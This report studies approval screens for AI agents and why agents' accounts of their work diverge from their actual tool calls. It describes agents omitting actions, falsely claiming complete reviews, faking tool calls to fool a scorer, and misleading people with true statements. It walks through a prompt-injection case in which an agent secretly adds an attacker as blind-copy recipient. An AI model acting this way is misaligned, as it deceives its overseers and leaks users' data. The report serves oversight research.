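# Human approval screens for AI agents that do not depend on the model's own explanations

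## What does a reviewer see when an AI agent asks for approval?

An approval screen is the display on which a person, the reviewer, accepts or refuses an action that an AI agent is about to take. An agent is a language model that can use tools to send email, operate a browser, edit files or run commands on a computer. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many products require the reviewer's approval before the agent takes consequential ones. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found this kind of approval in 15 of them, including the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

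The reviewer decides by reading text, some of which comes from the software that will carry out the action and some from the model that proposed it. The model can describe its action wrongly, either by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated it. A reviewer who relies on a wrong description approves a different action from the one the software carries out.

### From the model's request to the action

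A language model on its own produces only output for other software to read. According to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the model emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result is returned to the conversation. The software around the model is called the host. The request is called a tool call, and it contains the name of a tool and the exact values passed to it. For an email, the values are the addresses, the subject line and the body. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the same loop, in which the developer's application first offers the model a set of tools, and the model writes its reply from the output the application returns.

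Between the request and the execution there is a moment when the host holds a complete call and nothing has happened yet. Approval takes place there:

1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. The host checks the call against its rules and, if they do not settle the matter, pauses.
3. The reviewer looks at the approval screen and accepts or refuses.
4. The host runs the call, or returns the refusal to the model.

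Anthropic's development kit for building agents on Claude follows this pattern closely. When a call needs permission, the kit pauses and passes the tool's name and input to the developer's application, which draws whatever screen the developer has designed. The pause can last indefinitely. If the user allows the call, the tool runs with the values the model requested, unless the application returns changed ones. If the user refuses, the model receives a message with the reason and may try another approach. The user can also approve a call and store a rule that lets later matching calls skip the prompt.

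How often a reviewer sees a request depends on the second step, which varies considerably between hosts. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose developers sort every action by how reversible it is. The prototype always asks the user before uploading a file and never asks before scrolling a page. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a second language model judges whether to ask. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, Codex lets actions run freely inside a sandbox (a sealed-off working area) and prompts the user only when an action would cross its boundary.

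Some hosts run tool calls without pausing for approval. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which outside servers offer tools to agents, recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that the user see the tool's inputs before the call is sent. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) tested seven hosts under default approval settings by asking each to delete a single note. When the server had only attached an annotation to the tool, five hosts deleted the note without a prompt. Of the other two, one prompted, and one refused because it was running with no user present to approve. A second version of the server required a flag in the call before it would delete, and on the same five hosts the model set the flag itself. Because the user had asked for the deletion, these results show only that a pause for approval is not guaranteed.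 They also show that a confirmation flag does not involve a reviewer if the model can set it.

### Three texts and their authors

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents. They distinguish three texts that a session with an agent can leave behind.

The stated plan is what the agent announces it will do, either in prose or as a task list. The model writes it.

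The action record is the log of the tool calls, with their values and results. The host writes it as the calls go through, and the model doesn't write any of it.

The model also writes the final report, which is the last message to the user and describes what the agent did and what resulted.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had an action record for 5,475 of their sessions, but a plan, a record and a report together for only 2,327, mainly because they could recover a stated plan in fewer than half. The plan and the report are both model-written accounts, meaning texts in which a model describes its intentions, its pending action or its finished work. An explanation is the part of an account in which the model argues why an action is right.

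An approval request comes during a session, before there is any final report. The host has a record of everything so far and the full pending call. The model can add a sentence or two about what the call is for, and in many designs this explanation is what the reviewer sees.

The pending call can be treated as independent of the model, even though the model chose every value in it, including the email's recipients and content. The mail program will use those values, whereas the model's description of the call has no effect on what is sent. The model could describe an email as going to one person when the call lists two, but it cannot use the call to send the email to anyone the call does not list.

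### The weekly report and the second recipient

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to email the weekly report to their boss. An attacker controls the agent. Attackers commonly gain such control through prompt injection, planting instructions in a web page, document or message that the agent reads. The agent prepares the email but adds the attacker's address as a blind copy, and it leaves that recipient out of the description it gives the reviewer.

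| | User's request | Pending tool call | Agent's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main recipient | The boss | The boss | The boss |
| Second recipient | None | An address the user never mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Subject | Weekly report | Weekly report | Weekly report |
| Content | The report | The report | The report |

Everything in the description is true, and a careful reviewer who compares it line by line with the original request finds no mismatch. The fact that would change the decision is in the call. If the screen shows only the description, the reviewer cannot find that fact, however closely they read.

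Kodathala and colleagues assume that the agent chooses every call and every word of its descriptions with hostile intent. This is sensible for testing a defence, but the example does not depend on it. An agent that added a colleague by mistake and then summarised the email carelessly would show the reviewer the same text.

### Three ways of asking

The simplest way for an agent to ask for approval is in its own chat. For example, the agent writes that it is about to send the weekly report to the boss, and the user types "yes". The agent controls the wording, and the answer comes back on a channel that the agent can write to and other people may be able to use. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which Shapira and colleagues attacked running agents. One agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came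 from the person who had requested the reset, in the same conversation, and that person was not the owner.

In Anthropic's development kit, Claude can ask the user one to four multiple-choice questions, such as which database a new project should use. Claude writes both the questions and the possible answers, and the application displays them and returns the user's selections. Permission requests reach the application through the same mechanism, but they contain a tool's name and input instead of questions written by Claude. Model-written options are adequate for learning a user's preference but a poor basis for consent to a particular tool call, because the user who picks one has not seen the call.

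A second method moves the request out of the chat onto a separate card, perhaps on the user's phone. The agent can no longer press the approval button, but it still supplies the text. In the weekly-report case, the card shows the same incomplete sentence as the chat did, so the reviewer learns nothing more. Kodathala and colleagues built a version of this card in which the software guarantees that the approved call runs unaltered. That guarantee doesn't help here, because the call already includes the second recipient when the reviewer approves it.

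In the third method, called trusted rendering, the host produces the card from the pending call, using code that the agent cannot influence. For the weekly report, Kodathala and colleagues show a card with both addresses in its title, a note that there are two recipients, and a list of the exact values the mail tool will receive. The agent's own sentence appears at the bottom, in a box labelled as untrusted. The host then runs only the call it displayed, a property known as binding.

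The device that shows the card does not determine where its text comes from, although product descriptions easily confuse the two. A phone can show a card worded by the agent, and the computer running the agent can show a card produced by the host. Kodathala and colleagues compare designs that include both arrangements. The important question for the second recipient is whether the text comes from the call.

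Products on the market do not fit neatly into these three types. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Actions and the default mode of the agent Manus showed little more than a request to allow the action, without context. Claude Code by default showed the raw command, and showed file changes as a diff, a line-by-line comparison of old and new text. Devin, a coding agent, asked users to approve an abstract plan. The model writes that plan, which is easier to read than a raw command. A raw command comes from the call itself, so the second recipient would appear somewhere in it, but Wang and colleagues judge that technical users can assess such text and that others typically cannot.

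### What "trusted" means

In this field, a component is "trusted" if the agent cannot write to it or change how it works, regardless of the component's quality. Kodathala and colleagues treat everything the agent can reach as untrusted: its own memory and context, the tools it can use, the outputs it reads, every surface it reads or writes (including the chat with the user), the machine it runs on, and any passwords or keys stored there. They trust the user's phone and a separate machine that checks and executes calls. They assume an attacker cannot get into either one, which is false if someone breaks into the phone.

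A trusted component can still be wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then requests a call that would send the file to the auditor. Because the tool is permitted and the auditor is an approved recipient, an accurate display of this one call looks harmless. The paper proposes a monitor that records the calls actually issued, ignores the agent's account of them, and traces which files derive from which data. In a test with no human participants and no agent tampering with the monitor, it detected 89.2% of 120 points at which a violation was about to occur.

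Trusted rendering also does not verify the contents it displays. If the body of an email contains a false statement, the card shows that statement unchanged. The card for the weekly report also shows where the request originated, but this information rests only on the agent's claim, so the card marks it as asserted and unverified. Similarly, the Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat the tool annotations that outside providers supply as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A reviewer may also see both addresses on the card and still approve the request. Kodathala and colleagues say their design cannot prevent this. All their approvers are simulations or language models, so their results do not measure how often people would do it.

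### Approval before an action and review of finished work

Reviewers also read model-written accounts after the work is done. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe the usual pattern, in which a developer gives a coding agent a task, steps away, returns to a message about edited files and passing tests, perhaps glances at a diff, and moves on. In the prototype described by Mozannar and colleagues, an action guard stops a risky step before it runs. Once the task is complete, the user can check the final answer separately, either by going through a record of the agent's actions step by step or by asking follow-up questions, which produce more model-written text.

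A reviewer approving a pending call can prevent its effect by refusing, while a reviewer of finished work has to check a whole session, sometimes hundreds of calls, and can only correct what has already happened. Correction is often enough. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 0.3% of the 355,942 actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as recursive deletion. But an email to the wrong person also can't be undone, so the reviewer has to see the second recipient before deciding.

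Some products ask for consent even earlier, before the agent has proposed any call. The prototype by Mozannar and colleagues shows the user a plan in plain language, which the user can edit and must accept before work starts. This catches misunderstandings of the task with little effort. For the weekly report, the plan would include a step for emailing the boss, and the user would be right to accept it. But the plan would not show the second recipient, because the agent adds it only when filling in the call.

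## Why do a model's accounts of its own work differ from what it did?

Nothing guarantees that a model's account of its work matches what it did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%).

A model's account can differ from its work because the model leaves out actions or describes the plan it announced instead of what it did. Its training may have rewarded text that looks right to a reader. Outside text that the model reads while working can also change both its actions and its description of them.

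Most of the evidence concerns coding agents' final reports, because those sessions leave a log to check the reports against. The explanation on an approval screen is only a sentence or two, written before the action, so the reports' error rates do not carry over directly. But the same kind of model writes both, and the causes apply to both.

### Omission

The 5,851 sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied come from SWE-chat, a public collection, and 83% of them used Claude Code. For each session, a language model split the final report into separate claims. Matching rules then linked each claim to at most one action in the log, and a language model decided the cases that the rules could not place. Omission is the share of the log that no claim refers to:

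Omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

An invented session shows how this works. A user asks an agent to fix a login bug, and the session leaves these three texts:

| Text | Content | Types of action |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | Read the settings, edit the login code, run the tests | read, write, execute |
| Action record | Two files read, the login code edited, four more files read, three of them edited | read, read, write, read, read, read, read, write, write, write |
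| Final report | "I read the settings, fixed the login code and ran the tests" | read, write, execute |

The log lists ten actions. The claims about the settings and the login code match one action each, and the claim about the tests matches none. The report therefore leaves out eight of the ten actions, so omission is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. One of the omitted edits might have changed who can log in as an administrator.

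Across the 5,115 real sessions with a usable report and log, mean omission was 0.906, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven on average. Much of this omission is unavoidable, because the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. A report that covered everything would be as long as the log. The matching method also raises the figure, because a sentence that accurately summarises ten edits is counted as covering only one.

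Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the final report alone. They gave the report to a language model, rather than a person, and asked it to list the actions by type. They scored the list against the log with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and surplus entries. The mean was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

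Omissions in a report were also a weak warning sign, since the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents' reports omit, using 4,799 questions about the state of the work in 37 coding tasks, including failures, progress and risks. A language model scored 52.0% when it read only the agents' reports and 92.7% when it had the full record. The agents themselves scored 93.6% when asked directly, so they had the information but had not reported it. Some omissions are harmless, such as routine file reads, but the gap between reports and full record was still 36 points on questions that two other models both judged relevant to a supervisor.

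In one of these sessions, an agent working on the web framework Django noticed a risk in its fix. With certain customised user accounts, changing a password and then visiting from another device could cause a server error instead of a normal logout. The agent did not convey this in its progress reports, so a supervisor who read them would have had no reason to ask about it.

Two human annotators examined a sample of the facts that the model could not recover from the reports. They estimated that between 55% and 59% of the gap came from things the report mentioned without enough detail to answer the question. When Xu and colleagues added a bare mention of the missing fact, the model's answers did not improve. Adding the supporting evidence from the record raised recovery by 19 points over the bare mention.

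### Drift towards the stated plan

Agents also depart from their plans, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured by how much:

Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ |P|

P is the plan, L is the log, and |P| is the number of planned steps. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the largest number of steps that appear in both the plan and the log in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the invented session, the log contains a read followed by a write but no execution, so it matches two of the three planned steps and divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

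That is also the median for the 2,646 real sessions with both a log and a recoverable plan. On average, the agents dropped 28% of their planned steps. Divergence did not predict whether the developer later had to correct the code, so it was not a sign of poor work. An agent should change its plan when the bug turns out to be in a different file.

The final report is inaccurate when it does not reflect the change. To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich computed the share of the report's steps that appear, in order, in the plan, and subtracted the share that appear in the log. A positive result means the report resembles the plan more than the work. In the invented session, all three of the report's steps appear in the plan but only two appear in the log, so the result is 1 − 0.67, or 0.33.

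Reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. Across 2,327 sessions, the median difference in closeness was zero, and the report was closer to the plan in 38.7%. But the difference shifted towards the plan as agents' actions diverged from it (rank correlation 0.55). Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents did exactly what they had planned, and closer to the plan when agents abandoned it.

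Controlling for the lengths of the plan, log and report hardly changed the finding, but part of the link may be arithmetic, because a log that lacks the planned steps raises divergence and can also lower the report's overlap with the log. The measure uses only six types of action, so a command that runs tests and one that deletes a folder both count as "execute". The data also don't show why the drift happens. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that training may favour coherent stories, or that models may use the plan as an outline when they summarise, and they make no claim about intent.

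Drift is a particular problem when the user has accepted a plan in advance. If the agent's final account repeats the plan instead of describing what the agent did, it seems to confirm that the agent kept to the plan. For example, if the plan was to email the weekly report to the boss, a message saying that the agent emailed the boss matches the plan even if the agent also sent copies to other people.

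### Comparing accounts with records

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used another language model to check each claim against the log, but the check failed when they tested it by hand. With the model's verdicts hidden, they judged whether any logged action supported each of 99 claims on which it had given a verdict. They marked 36 claims as supported, whereas the model had marked 66. In 37 cases the model marked a claim as supported and they did not; the reverse happened in only seven. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185.

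The unsupported claims often appeared alongside related activity that made them plausible. One agent wrote "All tests pass" in a session where it had only searched the text of test files. Another wrote that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log ended with a status check. A lenient checker can easily mistake this related activity for the action claimed.

Because of this result, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support, which is, if anything, too low. The omission figure is safer in this respect because a lenient model can only count more actions as mentioned, which would lower the figure.

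Yang and colleagues had more success by giving a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, a list of the ways reports typically go wrong. Their detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in a hand-labelled set, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. Automated checks can therefore work much better than the one that failed, although this detector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight and was tested against its own developers' labels.

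A pull request is a proposal to merge a code change into a project. It resembles an approval request more than a final report does, because a reviewer reads a description and decides before the change takes effect. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a severe mismatch in 406 (1.7%).

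This figure is not directly comparable with the 37% because the two studies measured different things. Gong and colleagues scored each description by comparing its length with the size of the change, the kinds of file it mentioned with the kinds changed, and its wording with the type of task. The score does not test whether a particular claim is true. On 600 pull requests that people had labelled, it caught only 55% of the clearly misaligned descriptions, so the 1.7% reflects the more obvious cases.

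Among 432 pull request descriptions that people judged partly or wholly misaligned with the code, 45.4% described changes that were not in the code, and 22.0% left out significant changes. Human maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a severe mismatch, compared with 80.0% of the rest. The study does not establish whether the descriptions led to the rejections, and the maintainers could also look at the code.

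### Training that rewards looking right

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second rates highly. If raters overlook certain errors, training can favour outputs with those errors over honest ones that look weaker.

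Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported an early experiment on this with human evaluators. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, with the passage and the model's argument in front of them. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Training barely improved the models' correctness, but people accepted wrong outputs much more often:

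| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general preference reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few simple tests the students wrote.

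Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and disputed that. In the story task, the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that assigned the rewards was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether it was right.

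When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the story experiments and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading pattern disappeared. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy fell back close to chance but the misleading pattern did not return, which suggests that the first result was fragile. They did not repeat the study with people or rerun the programming experiment, where the cuts affected roughly a third of the problems. Wen and colleagues told Chandna's team that the limited information was deliberate and realistic.

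The 2024 result still supports a claim narrower than its title, that a model rewarded only for sounding right can learn to convince people of wrong answers. How often this happens in well-run training is a separate question, but even Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

In a more recent study, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, all small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. A language model then classified what the agents disclosed. By its classification, the agent falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%.

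The false claims hid real failures. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The rates should not be generalised to all work, because the researchers made the tasks demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Smyth and colleagues think training is a likely cause but did not test it. A grader who sees only the final answer may prefer a confident report to one that admits a gap. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they claimed, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it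 for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave a misleading account in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

Pressure to look successful can affect an agent's record of its actions as well as its prose. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents expected an automated scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A log is therefore a useful check on an agent only if the agent cannot write to it.

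### Outside text that steers the agent

Models can act on something they have read without acknowledging it. Researchers study this by adding a hint to a question, usually a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the model follows the hint, they check whether its stated reasoning mentions it. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did not mention the hint. For some types of hint, the models acknowledged the influence in as few as 25% of cases.

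Many current models write a long passage of "thinking" before the visible answer, and the two can differ sharply. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking passages and in none of its answers. Step-3.5-Flash did so in 97.8% of its thinking passages and 3.0% of its answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 97.8% and 5.3%.

The exact rates depend on the classification method. Two automated methods in the same study gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%, and their results differed by 43 percentage points on one type of hint. The difference between thinking and answers in these three models is larger still. An explanation on an approval screen is part of the visible output, so it may well omit an influence that appeared in the model's thinking.

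Attackers can use prompt injection to exploit the gap between what a model does and what it reports. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final response gave the user no sign of it. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, including at least one against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

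These are rates per attempt by people trying to break the systems. Most users will face far fewer attacks, but an attacker who can try repeatedly can succeed even at a low rate. Security researchers have also shown that attackers can forge the content of approval dialogs.

Better reporting habits would only partly help against prompt injection, because the attacker's text also influences the model's account of its work. Both the action and the account then serve the attacker's purpose.

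### Accounts that mislead without a false sentence

Suppose the agent in the invented session had written only that it read the settings and fixed the login code. Both statements would be true, but the user would not learn that the agent had edited three other files, one of which controlled administrator access, or that the tests had never run.

Agents can mislead without saying anything false. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, 213 runs ended with a report that did not falsely claim a complete review but did not disclose the unread files either. *Trilemma* (2026) placed agents in staffing discussions where honesty, confidentiality and completing the task conflicted, and 66 agents misdirected the others without making any specific false claim. One tactic was to disclose that a colleague was badly unprepared for a task but present this as a chance to grow. Because these agents had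 invented nothing, they often reasoned that their behaviour was honest.

Training may encourage this too. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured paltering, or misleading someone with true statements. After RLHF, paltering increased by 57.8% on the Marketplace benchmark but by only 4.1% on a political neutrality benchmark.

True but misleading accounts also pass the most natural check, which is to look in the record for support for each sentence of the account. Every sentence about the settings and the login code would pass. To find the edits that the account leaves out, a checker has to start from the record and check whether the account mentions each important action. For the weekly report, the first method confirms that the boss is a recipient but misses the other address, which the second method finds.

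## When do explanations lead people to accept wrong answers or actions?

Explanations lead people to accept wrong answers mainly when they make an answer seem more likely to be right without making it easier to check. When an explanation does make checking easier, it can help people catch more errors. The evidence comes from experiments in which people judged an AI's answers or worked alongside an agent. None of the main studies asked people to accept or refuse a tool call, and only experiments that vary the approval screen can directly test how explanations affect that decision.

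Researchers call accepting an AI's output when it is wrong overreliance, and rejecting it when it is right underreliance. A reviewer's overall accuracy can hide overreliance, because overreliance concerns only the wrong outputs. If an agent is right 98 times in 100, a reviewer who approves everything decides correctly 98% of the time but accepts every wrong action.

Wen and colleagues measured the effect of training on how often people accepted wrong outputs. Measuring the effect of the explanation itself requires an experiment that compares people who see an output with an explanation to people who see the same output without one.

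### More agreement with right and wrong advice

In early studies, people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI was usually much better at the task than the people it advised, so they could improve simply by agreeing with it more often. In one study, workers asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

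Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. After screening, each of these conditions had about 100 people.

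The explanations for reviews were highlighted words or phrases. For LSAT questions, the researchers prepared arguments of at most two sentences, which are closer to what an agent might write on an approval screen. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy, and on the reviews they could not reach the larger bonuses just by copying the AI.

The AI's recommendations made people more accurate, but adding explanations brought no measurable further improvement. On beer reviews, participants were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with a recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when the AI also explained its choice. On both the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations of the recommended answer made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. This raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, two effects that the overall averages don't show.

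Book reviews were an exception, because explanations there improved accuracy by 5% over the confidence score alone when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise these mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the AI less after seeing a few obvious errors.

The researchers also tried showing the case for the alternative answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed less often with doubtful recommendations, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Yet on beer reviews, 70% of those who saw this format with the researchers' own highlights rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score. A reviewer's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it improves decisions.

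### Less overreliance when checking is cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier experiments covered too narrow a range of tasks. In many of them, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, to check an AI's argument about a reading passage, a participant has to read the passage, and could then answer the question without the AI. Some people may therefore skip the reading and accept the AI's answer.

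In five studies with 731 participants in total, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, so that the two kinds of effort could be varied separately. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance, as in earlier research. In harder mazes, participants who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw only the suggestion. The reduction was larger when the explanation took less effort to understand.

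Participants relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more. In the last study, they placed a higher financial value on an explanation when it was easy to understand and when the maze was hard.

A maze is a favourable case for explanations because the screen shows everything a person needs to check the suggestion. When an agent says an email is routine, the reviewer has nothing comparable to check that claim against.

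### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain both sets of results by costs and benefits. People weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain from it, often without being aware of doing so, and rely on the AI when checking does not seem worthwhile. The researchers describe this in words, but for an approval request it can take the form of a simple inequality. Checking pays if:

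chance of error × chance of detection × loss > cost of checking

The chance of error is how likely the reviewer thinks the action is to be wrong. The chance of detection is how likely a check is to reveal an error if there is one. The loss is the harm from approving a wrong action, and the cost is the reviewer's time and effort, in the same units as the loss.

Suppose an agent asks to pay a supplier's invoice. The reviewer thinks 2% of such requests are wrong and that a check would catch 80% of the errors. A wrong payment would lose $2,000, and checking takes $5 worth of time. Checking would save an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $2,000, or $32, so it is well worth the $5.

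Now the agent adds that the invoice matches an approved purchase order. The reviewer finds this convincing and lowers their estimate of the chance of error to 0.002. Checking then seems to be worth only $3.20, less than it costs, so the reviewer skips it.

The payment has not changed. If 2% of requests are still wrong, skipping the check saves $5 of the reviewer's time but gives up $32 of protection, an average loss of $27 per request. Skipping is reasonable given what the reviewer believes, but the belief is false. In this example, the reviewer will skip the check if an explanation lowers their estimate of the chance of error below about 1 in 320.

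An explanation can also help a reviewer catch a wrong action by making it cheaper to check. If the reviewer had to search old files for the purchase order, checking might cost $40 and not be worth doing. An explanation that linked to the right order could reduce the cost to $5.

| Situation | Believed chance of error | Value of checking | Cost of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, order easy to find | 0.02 | $32 | $5 | Check |
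| Reassuring explanation, order easy to find | 0.002 | $3.20 | $5 | Skip |
| No explanation, order hard to find | 0.02 | $32 | $40 | Skip |
| Explanation links to the order | 0.02 | $32 | $5 | Check |

On this account, the explanations in the study by Bansal and colleagues made people more confident in the AI but saved them little effort, while the explanations in the harder mazes saved them a lot. This is an interpretation, since Bansal and colleagues did not measure how likely participants thought each error was. Vasconcelos and colleagues say only that the earlier results could be partly due to how much effort checking took.

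The chance of detecting an error matters as much as the other factors. For the weekly report, a reviewer whose screen shows only the agent's description has almost no chance of detecting an error, so checking has almost no value, however large the possible loss. Warning the reviewer to be careful does not change that.

The inequality simplifies how people behave. It leaves out trust and the satisfaction of doing a job well, two factors that Vasconcelos and colleagues mention but did not study. People also differ in how much effort the same check takes them. The loss may fall on someone else, such as the reviewer's employer, and the reviewer may then check less than the full loss would justify.

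### Explanations that make false headlines more believable

The invoice example assumes that a few words from a model can change how likely an error seems. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested a similar assumption with 1,192 people in the United States. About half judged news headlines, and the rest judged trivia statements.

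Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then revise the rating. Some participants saw only a label, such as "This is false". Others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the feedback was deceptive, meaning it called a true statement false or a false one true. One deceptive explanation, for a made-up headline about an event, described a nationwide bus tour and named a city on its route.

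*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version and covers the 589 people who judged headlines. The figures below also concern headlines but come from the 2024 preprint. At least one of the trivia answers was doubtful, because the researchers counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true, although flight recorders are orange.

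| Regression estimate on the five-point scale | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a deceptive label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanation therefore added a little over 40% to the effect of the label. It made a wrong verdict more believable, which supports the assumption in the invoice example. But the label alone had the larger effect, so a model can also mislead people without explaining its verdict. An approval screen that left out the agent's reasons but kept its statement that an action was safe would remove only part of the agent's influence.

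Participants also changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. This comparison deserves less weight because the researchers had not registered it in advance and the cause of the difference is unclear. They suggest that false explanations are more novel or emotional, but it could also be that participants whose first rating was already roughly right had little room to move towards the truth and a lot of room to move away from it.

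Personal characteristics offered little protection. People who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not significantly less affected by deceptive feedback. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more when the headlines came with a deceptive explanation. The study did not test what these participants knew, so overconfidence may be the reason.

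Participants believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, when the explanation did not logically support the label. For true headlines, the difference was not significant. A reviewer can sometimes spot a bad argument without outside information, but a logical explanation can still start from a false claim. If an agent writes that a payment is safe because the supplier is already approved, the reviewer has to check the supplier list to find out whether that is true.

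### Trust in wrong answers with polished explanations

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied explanations that an attacker might design to keep people's trust in a wrong answer. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation, and rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 7. Ten answers were correct and 30 were wrong. The language model Llama 3.3 wrote the explanations, and the researchers removed those that a language model had rated least trustworthy.

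The researchers varied the explanations along four dimensions:

- Reasoning mode, such as an analogy or a step-by-step argument.
- Type of evidence, such as citations and statistics or a mathematical proof.
- Communication style, which could be neutral, empathetic or flattering.
- Presentation format, either plain text or text with visual emphasis.

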